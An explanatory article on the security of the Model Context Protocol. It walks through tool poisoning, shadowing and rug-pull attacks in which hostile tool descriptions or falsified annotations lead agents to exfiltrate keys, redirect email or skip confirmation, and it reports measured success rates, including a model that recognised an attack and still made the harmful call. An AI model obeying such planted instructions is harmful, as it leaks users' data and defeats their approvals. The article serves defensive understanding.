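# Tool descriptions, tool changes and approvals as security boundaries for AI agents

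## How an AI agent gets its tools and what a user approves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox or editing files. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to act. These are ordinary software functions that the surrounding program runs when the model's output calls for them. Outside companies and individual developers write many of these tools, run them on their own machines and can change them at any time. A user or an administrator usually has to approve a tool before the agent can use it. How much protection this approval gives depends on what the person approved and whether it changes afterwards.

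The main open standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security, calls it the de facto standard (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025). The project that maintains MCP reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

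### The parts and the order of events

The host is the application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). It connects to the model, keeps the conversation and asks the user for approval. A server is a program that offers tools to a host. It can be local, running on the user's computer, or remote, running on somebody else's and reachable over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component inside the host that uses the protocol to communicate with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. A server should receive only the information it needs, with no access to the full conversation or to other servers.

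Suppose a developer publishes a small weather server, and a user of VS Code installs it.

1. VS Code asks whether the user trusts the server, and starts it if the answer is yes.
2. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool it offers.
3. The host combines these definitions with those from every other connected server and places them in the model's context, the text that the model takes in before it produces an answer.
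4. The user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. The model produces a structured request that names the forecast tool and gives "Leeds" as the town.
5. The host intercepts this request. It may show the request to the user and wait for a yes or no.
6. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code and returns the forecast.
7. The host adds the forecast to the context, and the model writes its reply.

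The definition in step 2 might look like this, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "title": "Town forecast",
  "description": "Returns tomorrow's forecast. Use it for questions about rain.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "town": { "type": "string", "description": "Town to look up" }
    },
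    "required": ["town"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "rain": { "type": "boolean" } }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The model and the client use the `name` to call the tool, while the optional `title` is for display to people. The `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does and, often, when to use it. The `inputSchema` defines the arguments the tool accepts, each of which can have its own description. The optional `outputSchema` defines the form of the result. A definition can also include icons.

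The last field, `annotations`, holds optional hints about the tool's behaviour. A March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a server leaves the hints out, a host should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. Many servers leave them out, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

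The definition doesn't include the code that fetches the forecast. The protocol doesn't check that the code matches the definition, so a tool with a read-only hint can still delete files.

Step 5 contains a "may" because MCP recommends human confirmation without requiring a particular form of it. The current rules for tools state that there "should" always be a person able to refuse a call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the previous revision, uses stronger wording and states that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool. It also states that MCP cannot enforce this at the protocol level. The host and its settings therefore determine whether anyone sees the request about Leeds before it goes out.

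A revision of July 28, 2026 changed how these messages travel, but not the order described above. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of the opening handshake and of sessions that could stay open between client and server, so each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server may no longer offer different tools on different connections, although it may still tailor the list to the caller's access rights. Clients can also cache tool lists. Every list must include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat it as fresh, and `cacheScope`, which governs whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy. The specification's weather example sets `ttlMs` to 300,000, or five minutes. A client must subscribe to be notified of changes, and it fetches the list again when a notice arrives.

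### Four different approvals

"The user approved the tool" can refer to four separate decisions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude covers all of them in one product.

| Approval | What it permits | How a Claude user gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a server | The host contacts the server and loads its tools | Adds a "custom connector" by the server's web address |
| Enabling a tool | The agent may use this particular tool | Leaves the tool available instead of setting it to "Blocked" |
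| Allowing a call | The server runs the tool once, with particular arguments | Accepts the request that appears during the chat |
| Granting account access | The host acts in the user's account with an outside service | Signs in to the service and accepts the permissions it lists |

Different people may make these decisions. On Claude's company plans, an owner normally adds the connector for the whole organisation, and each member then signs in with a personal account. The member who allows a call may never have checked who runs the server.

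A local server can cause harm before the agent calls any of its tools. VS Code's documentation warns that such servers can run arbitrary code on the user's machine. VS Code asks the user to confirm that they trust a server when it first starts and again when its configuration changes, but not if the user starts it directly from the configuration file.

Approval of single calls is the most visible of the four, and the easiest to switch off. In one of Claude's set-ups, every tool from a custom connector starts at "Ask each time", but the user can choose "Always allow" for a tool or skip approvals for the entire connector. In GitLab's coding assistant, a line in the configuration file can approve every tool on a server or only the tools it names. Without that line, the user must approve each tool by hand in the session. VS Code automatically approves calls to servers that run inside its sandbox,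 an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. A user who picks "Always allow" after reading one harmless request has also approved every later call to that tool, whatever its arguments.

Account access works through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person signs in and consents at an authorization server, which issues an access token that the program sends with each request. The token comes with named permissions called scopes, such as `files:read`, and the receiving server should refuse any request that goes beyond them.

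Under OAuth, the user consents when the authorization server issues the token. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never specifically pictured. The host's settings are separate from the OAuth grant, so blocking a tool in Claude does not narrow the scopes of a token that has already been issued. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, the user withdraws the access itself by disconnecting the connector or revoking the permission in the outside service's security settings. Until then, a misled agent can still use whatever the token allows, which is the confused-deputy problem.

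Not every server uses OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment they run in. A user can therefore connect a local server that already has working credentials without ever seeing a consent screen.

### Two meanings of "security boundary"

A security boundary is a line between parties with different levels of trust, where something the less trusted party doesn't control must check what crosses. People use the term for the place where untrusted input enters a system, which a designer marks on a diagram as needing a check. They also use it for the mechanism that performs the check and enforces a rule.

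Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* discusses this overlap and prefers "trust boundary" where Microsoft uses "security boundary". It also cites a stricter definition from Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, who describes a security boundary as a wall that code and data can pass only when a security policy authorises it. Microsoft's published criteria for Windows list the boundaries it intends to defend with security updates, including the one between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent to system-wide changes, is not on the list. Microsoft classes it as an additional layer of defence and does not, by default, issue security updates for ways around it. This is a useful precedent for tool approvals because it shows that a vendor can keep a consent prompt without treating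 it as a security boundary.

Tool metadata, the content of tool definitions, is a boundary in the first sense because it is text from another party that goes straight into the model's context. Current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt, as David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A hostile description can therefore steer the model, an attack called tool poisoning.

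Metadata cannot be a boundary in the second sense, because the server that needs checking writes it. MCP's designers argued over this when they introduced annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to trust. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The March post from Model Context Protocol concludes that a guarantee against data leaving the system has to come from network controls or sandboxing.

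A company that runs its own servers can still sensibly let a read-only hint remove a confirmation prompt. The trust is justified because the company knows who runs the server, and the host's policy enforces it. According to the same post, most clients don't make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted.

The approval prompt falls between the two senses. A host that holds a call until the user answers enforces a rule, and the server cannot answer for the user. But the user decides based on a tool name and description from the server, and on arguments that the model wrote after reading them. The prompt also covers only tool calls. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes how a malicious server can influence the model before any call to its tools, because the tool definitions are already in the model's context.

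### Who may be hostile or compromised

The server's author may be dishonest from the start, or may publish a useful tool and alter it after people have installed it. An honest author may sell the project or hand it to a new maintainer. Users who approved the server because they trusted the original author may not notice the change.

An attacker may break into the server or the channel that delivers its updates. The survey by Gaire and colleagues includes attackers who tamper with installers or push out altered updates, as well as insiders who misuse servers that their own organisation runs. In these cases the author's good reputation helps the attacker, because it is why people installed the server.

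Another connected server is a less obvious source of trouble. MCP's design keeps servers from reading one another's messages, but the host gives all their tool definitions to the same model, so text from the weather server ends up beside the definition of the user's email tool. Two servers may also each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification recommends that hosts add a server identifier to tell them apart. A server's own name for itself is unsuitable as that identifier because another server can use the same name. The reference for MCP's Python software kit describes the server's stated identity as "self-reported and unverified" and rules out its use for security.

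People who don't control a server can also get text into the context through content that a legitimate tool fetches. The March post describes an attack in which researchers used the description of a Google Calendar event, which a calendar server passed to the model. Careful vetting of servers does not prevent this, and VS Code's security guidance warns that trusting a publisher does not make every tool result safe.

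## Tool descriptions as instructions to the model

Developers write tool descriptions to influence what a model does. The first sentence of the weather tool's description states what the tool returns, and the second is an instruction about when to use it. A model that ignored the second sentence would choose its tools badly. In tool poisoning, an attacker exploits this dependence by writing a description that contains instructions to act against the user's interest, such as by passing on a private file. The model may follow these instructions as it would any other guidance about a tool.

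### How documentation becomes instruction

The host builds each request to the model from the system prompt (the host developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the user's messages and any earlier tool results. The model processes all of this as one sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but a sentence in a tool description can still affect the model as a sentence in the system prompt would. Some current models refuse poisoned descriptions nearly every time, so Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, goes too far in calling tool descriptions and system prompts indistinguishable once they are in the context. Still, a model must judge from a passage's wording and position whether to follow it, and the attacker chooses the wording.

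As *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out, an MCP tool description can be of any length and contain anything, and no field separates sentences that describe the tool from sentences that give the model orders. The paper proposes adding such a field, although a hostile server would fill it in itself. Descriptions of individual arguments are equally unrestricted. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the problem to tool selection, where the host presents each tool's name, description and input schema together, so text in any of them can change the model's choice.

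Honest developers use this influence too. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. About 65% of the descriptions only stated what the tool did, another 28% added conditions on its use, and 7% contained security guidance, such as warnings against misuse. To protect servers with flaws in their code, the researchers added security guidance to the descriptions and had the model review its own planned calls. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded. The defence assumes an honest server. Part of its effect comes from the review step, but it still relies on the model following instructions in tool descriptions, which also makes poisoning possible.

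### How descriptions differ from code, results and approval screens

The model receives a tool's definition but not its code, so a description can misstate what the code does. A malicious tool is harder to catch when its code is harmless but its description leads the model to do harm with another tool. A reviewer who reads only the code will find nothing wrong, and a sandbox around the tool's server won't stop the model from using tools on other servers.

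Tool results also bring other people's text into the context, but only after the model calls a tool. A description is there before the user asks for anything, and the host sends it again with each later request to the model. Results are also easier to filter in one respect, because a weather forecast, for example, has no reason to contain instructions, while a tool description often does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MCP-ITP* that attack methods designed for tool results succeed much less often when used in descriptions. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the other.

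The approval screen may show much less than the model receives, and MCP does not require the two to match. Rashidi sent eight kinds of hostile metadata from a working server to a working client, and all eight reached the text meant for the model. One used characters that do not display, so it left no visible trace in a simulated approval screen. Three independently written server libraries gave the same results. However, Rashidi's test did not include a model, and delivery alone does no harm. In Shaikh and Montaruli's 209 runs with similarly disguised text, no model acted on it.

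Abbreviated descriptions are probably a bigger problem than text hidden with special characters. A host that displays only a tool's name and a one-line summary hides most of a long description. According to the March post from Model Context Protocol, no client at that time showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts either.

### The Invariant Labs experiments

Invariant Labs, a developer of security products for agents, gave tool poisoning its name in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). The notification describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

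In the first, the researchers connected Cursor to a server whose tool added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read private files on the user's computer and put their contents into a spare argument. The agent did so, sending the server the user's login keys and a type of configuration file that often holds credentials for other services. Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the keys before approving.

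In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a hostile one offered a tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description contained a false rule that the email tool must send every message to an address the attacker controlled. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it sent the email to the attacker. The agent did not need to call the hostile tool for the attack to work. Invariant Labs calls this kind of interference between servers "shadowing".

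Shadowing is a problem for any system that approves servers one at a time. The trusted server's code and definition were exactly what the user had approved. A log of the tools used would have listed only the email tool, although the call's arguments contained the wrong address. Refusing every call to the hostile tool would have made no difference unless the host also removed the tool's definition from the context. The same applies to a hostile description introduced through a rug pull, a change made after approval.

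Both experiments are now dated. Invariant Labs tested one host with models from early 2025 and reported that the attacks worked, but did not measure how often.

### How often current models follow poisoned descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli made the broadest measurement so far, in July 2026. They tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which used the tool description. They ran each model through eleven agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In every run, the user made a harmless request, and the agent had access to an honest server with file and web tools, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret.

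They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that contained the secret or targeted the attacker's address, if it read a planted file, or if their test server received a request. By this measure, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed runs overall and 27.2% in the scenarios that used descriptions. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's web address in only 12.1% of the successes. In many of the others, the agent called a tool on the hostile server that recorded the call but sent nothing on. Counting these as successes seems fair, since a real attacker running the server would already have whatever the agent put in the arguments.

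The differences between models were enormous:

| Model | Successful attacks, all scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model performed the same tasks without an attack. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that a model recognises attacks, or that it handles tools too poorly to carry them out. Recognition is clearly part of the explanation for Opus 4.8, which cited the poisoned description in 223 refusals. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as an attack and still made the harmful call.

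The frameworks provided almost no protection. None checked descriptions for hostile content, and nine of the twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its tool-execution component rarely completed the outgoing call.

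Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems of this kind to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain said its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft replied that its documentation for the AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. The team behind the MCP software kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls. These answers are consistent with MCP's design, which makes the host responsible for security policy. A developer who builds a host from these components therefore has to add any check of descriptions separately.

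The July figures don't show a simple trend for better or worse as models advance. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model. Shaikh and Montaruli think the providers' safety training is the most likely explanation, though they did not test this. An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises its finding as more capable models often being easier to exploit.

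*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports higher rates for WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Hostile descriptions led the agent to call the attacker's tool in 38% of runs with a Claude Opus model, 62% with Gemini 2.5 and 78% with GPT-5.4. The study counted any call to the tool as a success, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from July. The agents still completed the user's task in 81% of these runs on average, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

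### Annotations: a label from the party it describes

Annotations are a harder case than descriptions because their main audience is the host. Software can act on a yes-or-no value without interpreting any prose, so a host can use one to decide whether to ask the user. For each of the four hints, the table gives the cautious default and one use that a host might make of it:

| Field | What it indicates | Value if absent | What a host might do |
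|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside systems | true | Treat its output with suspicion if true |

When the designers debated these fields, Basil Hosmer went further than Justin Spahr-Summers and wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The designers compromised by calling all the annotations hints, which left each client to decide how much to trust them.

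The March post from Model Context Protocol also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract is enforced by the system. The post argues that a safeguard that works only when an annotation is true needs a contract, enforced in the authorization layer, the transport or the tool's runtime environment. By this test, a display title is a reasonable hint because a false one only looks wrong. A read-only label from an unknown server is useless for deciding whether to skip confirmation, because skipping it makes sense only if the label is true.

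Take a server that offers a tool for tidying notes. The tool permanently deletes them, but the server labels it read-only and non-destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and development kits, which makes it possible to work out what would happen:

- Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, decides from the annotations whether to ask. It would run the tool without a prompt.
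- VS Code normally asks before a call but skips tools marked read-only, so it would not ask either.
- Six others, including Gemini CLI and Zed, ask before ordinary calls whatever the label.
- Thirty-two have no approval step by default, and would run the tool with a true label or a false one.

The remaining host, Qwen Code, lets a language model decide. Codex CLI and VS Code take the hint into account and would ask the user if the label were accurate, so the false label removes a safeguard. With a contract, the deletion would fail under any label. For example, the operating system could give the server's process only read access to the notes folder.

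Labeling a tool correctly offers no protection if the host ignores the label. Yao and colleagues also built a test server with a delete tool that they correctly marked as destructive, and they planted an instruction in another tool's results to delete an extra note. They tested the server with four development kits and five low-cost models. All 180 deletions that the models attempted on this server went ahead.

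Annotations could still help a lot when servers are honest. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with each of the 41 hosts and found no enforced human approval in 74.9% of the pairs. If every host required approval unless a tool's annotations declared it read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%, or to at least 10.6% counting tools that their search program missed. The remaining cases are destructive tools whose annotations wrongly declare them safe, and a hostile server can make its own tool one of them by setting one field.

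Asking more often would also mean more prompts about tools that aren't destructive. Among tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user faces a prompt would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. Missing annotations also lead to more prompts under such a policy. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in July and found no annotations on 26.0% of them, or 47.2% after excluding one publisher that supplied almost half of the tools. Only 3.1% of all the tools declared a destructive operation. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled servers that users install locally and found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

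Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April 2026 to consider proposals for new annotations, including labels for trust and sensitivity. The group is also considering whether tool results, as well as tool definitions, should carry annotations. It can only make recommendations. New labels could help a host notice risky combinations of tools, but an untrusted server could falsify them as easily as the four existing ones.

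A bare read-only hint has little effect on a model that reads it as text. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, such a hint led agents to call the attacker's tool in 6% of runs, compared with 59% for hostile descriptions. But Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks through annotation fields succeeded 24.3% of the time, so a host that passes those fields to the model should treat them as cautiously as it treats descriptions.

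### Better models and scanners as a remedy

Models may learn to ignore hostile descriptions. The July results support this view. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against each of Anthropic's three newest models in the test, compared with 12% to 15% for two slightly older ones. This is a large and immediate benefit for anyone choosing a model for an agent that handles private data.

It is less clear how far the figures would hold against a determined attacker, who can try new wording until something works. The 45 scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training data. Many agents also run on cheaper models, and users often don't know which model a product uses or when the provider replaces it.

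Scanners, which check descriptions before the model receives them, also have difficulty because legitimate descriptions are full of instructions. For *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran a pattern-matching scanner from Cisco on 33 servers with 433 tools and judged 21 of its 27 alerts false. All eight alerts for prompt injection came from ordinary instructions about the order in which to use tools. Two were for Context7, a popular server for programming documentation, which tells the model that it must call one tool before another. The audit is small and by one person, who describes one of the six "genuine" alerts as a false positive elsewhere in the same article. The eight injection alerts still illustrate the problem, because an attacker's instruction to call a tool first can have the same grammar as Context7's.

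Shaikh and Montaruli tested their own scanner, which looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine simply named another tool on the same server. The attacks it missed either came through a different channel, such as tool results, or used wording that the rules did not cover.

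If hostile descriptions are rare, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 7.2% can raise far more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose that 100 descriptions in 10,000 are hostile and that the scanner catches 44% of them. It would raise about 44 correct alerts and 713 false ones, so a reviewer would have to check about 17 alerts for each attack it caught. The scanner would miss more than half of the attacks.

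Commercial and open-source scanners have similar trouble. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often gave conflicting results. These alerts cover many kinds of flaw besides poisoned descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports an older test in which the scanner mcp-scan detected four of 120 deliberately malicious servers, all four of which had poisoned descriptions.

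Some hostile descriptions are hard to detect because they read like normal documentation. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) tested descriptions of this kind that led agents to prefer an attacker's tool to an honest one. Detectors caught at most 4.25% of them, and people in a user study could not tell them from benign descriptions. Training a model to refuse suspicious orders does not address this, because the model is supposed to choose the tool with the most suitable description. The harm then comes from the tool's code, which neither the model nor a scanner of descriptions examines.

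## Why a change after approval undermines consent

A person usually approves a tool once, but the tool can change while the approval stays in force. Simon Willison's weblog carried an early description of an attack that exploits this in April 2025. A user approves a safe-looking tool on day one, and by day seven it is sending the user's access keys to an attacker. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines a rug pull as a provider maliciously changing an approved tool's functions, data access or permissions without asking for consent again.

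The argument that such a change undermines consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An approval authorises a particular thing, under the description the person had at the time.
2. The host applies the approval to whatever the tool's or server's name later refers to.
3. The supplier can change what the name refers to at will.
4. After a change, the agent's actions therefore rest on consent that nobody gave.

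A user who approves the weather tool has agreed to send the name of a town to someone else's server and get a forecast back. The agreement does not cover sending the user's calendar, although no screen states its limits.

Whether a host applies an old approval to a changed tool depends on how its developers built it. Bhatt and colleagues describe clients that approve a tool by its name and show no new prompt while the name stays the same. In 2025, a related flaw in Cursor let a server's startup command change under an existing approval. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without approval, and that users often don't know about it.

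Suppliers can change an approved tool without breaking into anything. The operator of a remote server edits the definition or the code on its own machine. A local server's developer publishes a new version of the package, and many users' computers fetch the newest version each time the server starts. A post on DEV Community reported 502 server configurations set up like this. MCP allows a server's set of tools to change over time because developers need to fix mistakes and add features.

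Even an honest developer who adds a feature after approval goes beyond what users agreed to, though usually without harming anyone. In a rug pull, the attacker exploits the same ability to change a tool after approval, which exists for ordinary maintenance.

Three of the four approvals described earlier normally remain in force when a tool's definition changes: the connection to the server, the permission to use the tool and the access to the user's account. The fourth, approval of a single call, is a new decision each time unless the user has chosen "Always allow". But a user who sees a request for a forecast will interpret it according to the old description. If the new description redirects the user's email through shadowing, the approval prompt will be for the email tool, which hasn't changed.

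### An older flaw: time of check to time of use

Programmers have long called a similar flaw "time of check to time of use". Suppose a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a protected file, so the program overwrites a file it never checked.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a version of this problem with internet addresses. An attacker's domain name leads to a safe address when the client checks it, then to a machine inside the company's network when the client connects. The guidance suggests keeping the lookup result fixed between the check and the connection. It does not discuss the same gap for tool definitions.

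The flaw is easier to exploit in tool approvals than in the file example. The file attacker may have a fraction of a second to make the switch, while a tool's supplier has weeks or months and can wait until enough people have installed the tool. Repeating the check is also harder because a person performs it. A program can check a file's permissions thousands of times a day, but a user who had to review a tool before every call would soon stop paying attention.

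The usual remedies for the older flaw are to check again at the moment of use or to keep the exact object that passed the check. For tools, the equivalents are re-approval and pinning. Pinning is harder with a remote server because the host can keep a copy of the tool's definition but cannot access its code.

### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published a detailed example of a rug pull. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making custom agents, to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can use a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook connector for email, and an outside company's MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details against a reference database.

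| Step | What happens | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The team's service owner reviews the outside server and approves it | Nobody carries out a separate security review |
| Change | A developer rewrites the tool's description but leaves its name and user-facing summary alone | The supplier controls the server, and the configuration doesn't require re-approval |
| Question | An analyst asks about a supplier | This is a routine part of the analyst's job |
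| Collection | The agent retrieves and summarises the last thirty unpaid invoices | The database query runs with the analyst's permissions |
| Sending | The agent adds the summary to the bank-details call as an extra parameter | The server has been on the list of allowed destinations since its approval |
| Reply | The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker | The copying happens outside the company, and the analyst sees a normal result |

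The new description presents the invoice summary as necessary for detecting fraud. This makes the instruction more believable, because a service that checks bank details could have a legitimate reason to look for fraud.

The service owner agreed to have bank details checked, and the analyst only asked a question. Neither agreed to give an outside company thirty unpaid invoices. The company's own systems established that the analyst could read the invoices and that the agent could contact the server, but none established whether the server should receive them. Microsoft therefore locates the vulnerability in the trust boundary between the systems and recommends reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's system prompt.

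Microsoft says the scenario's second step applies only to configurations in which a changed description doesn't trigger re-approval. The model also has to follow the hostile instruction. Microsoft gives no success rate, but Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest that it would depend heavily on which model the company chose.

### How a changed definition reaches the model

Under the July 2026 specification, a client can learn of a change when its copy of the tool list expires or when it receives a notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the `ttlMs` value that sets the expiry time is only a hint from the server, which may change its tools sooner. After the copy expires, the client should fetch a new list when it next needs one.

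Suppose a client fetches the weather server's tool list at 9:00, with a lifetime of five minutes. At 9:01 the operator rewrites the description of the forecast tool. The client can use its old copy until 9:05. The next time it needs the list after that, it fetches the new description, and the host puts that description in the model's context. The specification doesn't involve the user at any point in this process.

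The delay varies. Most agents fetch the tool list only once per session, according to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026), so they would pick up the new description in the next session. MCP's Python SDK sets `ttlMs` to 0 by default, which marks the list as out of date as soon as it arrives, but clients can choose whether to follow that value, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

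A client subscribes to notices of tool changes by opening a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and setting `toolsListChanged` to true. If the client leaves that field out, the server must not send these notices. A server that supports them "should" send one when its tools change, so even a subscribed client can't count on getting one. The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed, so the client has to work out what changed.

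A notice immediately invalidates the cached list, so a subscribed client in the example could load the hostile description at 9:01 instead of 9:05. A developer could compare the old and new definitions when a notice arrives, but MCP doesn't require this. The sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes* fetches the new list and prints the number of tools, which stays the same when a supplier rewrites a description.

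The designers introduced `ttlMs` for efficiency. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) explains that many clients and servers have trouble keeping a stream open for notices, and that an expiry time lets them work without one. The proposal's security section covers the risk that a server sets too long a lifetime and leaves clients with old data, which it rates as minimal, but it doesn't cover hostile updates that arrive on time.

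A long lifetime could also help an attacker hide a change. If a server marks its tool list as "public", a shared gateway may store the list and serve it to all its users. An attacker could publish a hostile list with a long lifetime and then restore the clean one. The gateway might keep serving the hostile copy, while an investigator who contacted the server directly would find nothing wrong.

Model Context Protocol's current pages on tools, caching and security practice don't require renewed consent after a change. The rules for tools recommend clearly displaying the tools available to the model, but don't require it. The security guidance requires a consent dialog showing the full startup command before a client connects a new local server through one-click set-up, but it requires nothing similar when the server's tools later change.

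The March 2025 specification, in a copy published by Glama (2025), comes closer by stating that users should understand what each tool does before authorising its use. A host developer could take this to mean that a changed tool needs a new explanation and a new decision. But the sentence doesn't mention changes, and the NSA's warning suggests that many developers haven't read it that way.

MCP is much stricter about changes that affect account access than about changes to tool definitions. Under the July revision, a client must store its credentials under the identity of the authorization server that issued them, and must register again if that server changes. The security guidance requires servers that connect clients to other services to reject a sign-in request if the return address has changed without a new registration. It also lists silently changing the meaning of a scope as a common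 mistake. The designers therefore accept that some permissions should lapse when what they cover changes, but they haven't extended this rule to tool definitions.

### What has happened outside laboratories

The best-documented rug pull involved postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. The Hacker News (2025) dates this version to September 17, 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists it as the first malicious version.

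Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the developer had copied Postmark's server code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name.

The hostile change was in the code, not in the tool's metadata. Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a client that compared the old and new tool definitions would have found no difference. The attack also didn't need to mislead the model, which supplied the recipient, subject and text as usual. The server added the hidden recipient afterwards, so a user who read every approval prompt would have seen a correct request.

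The amount of stolen email is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the developer. It describes these figures as guesswork. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads and dates the first upload to September 15, two days before the hostile version.

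If ThaiCERT's date is correct, all fifteen clean versions appeared within about two days, and the package had much less time to earn users' trust than Koi's account suggests. Anyone whose first install was version 1.0.16 had a hostile package from the start, and was a victim of impersonation but not of a rug pull. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove the copies already installed.

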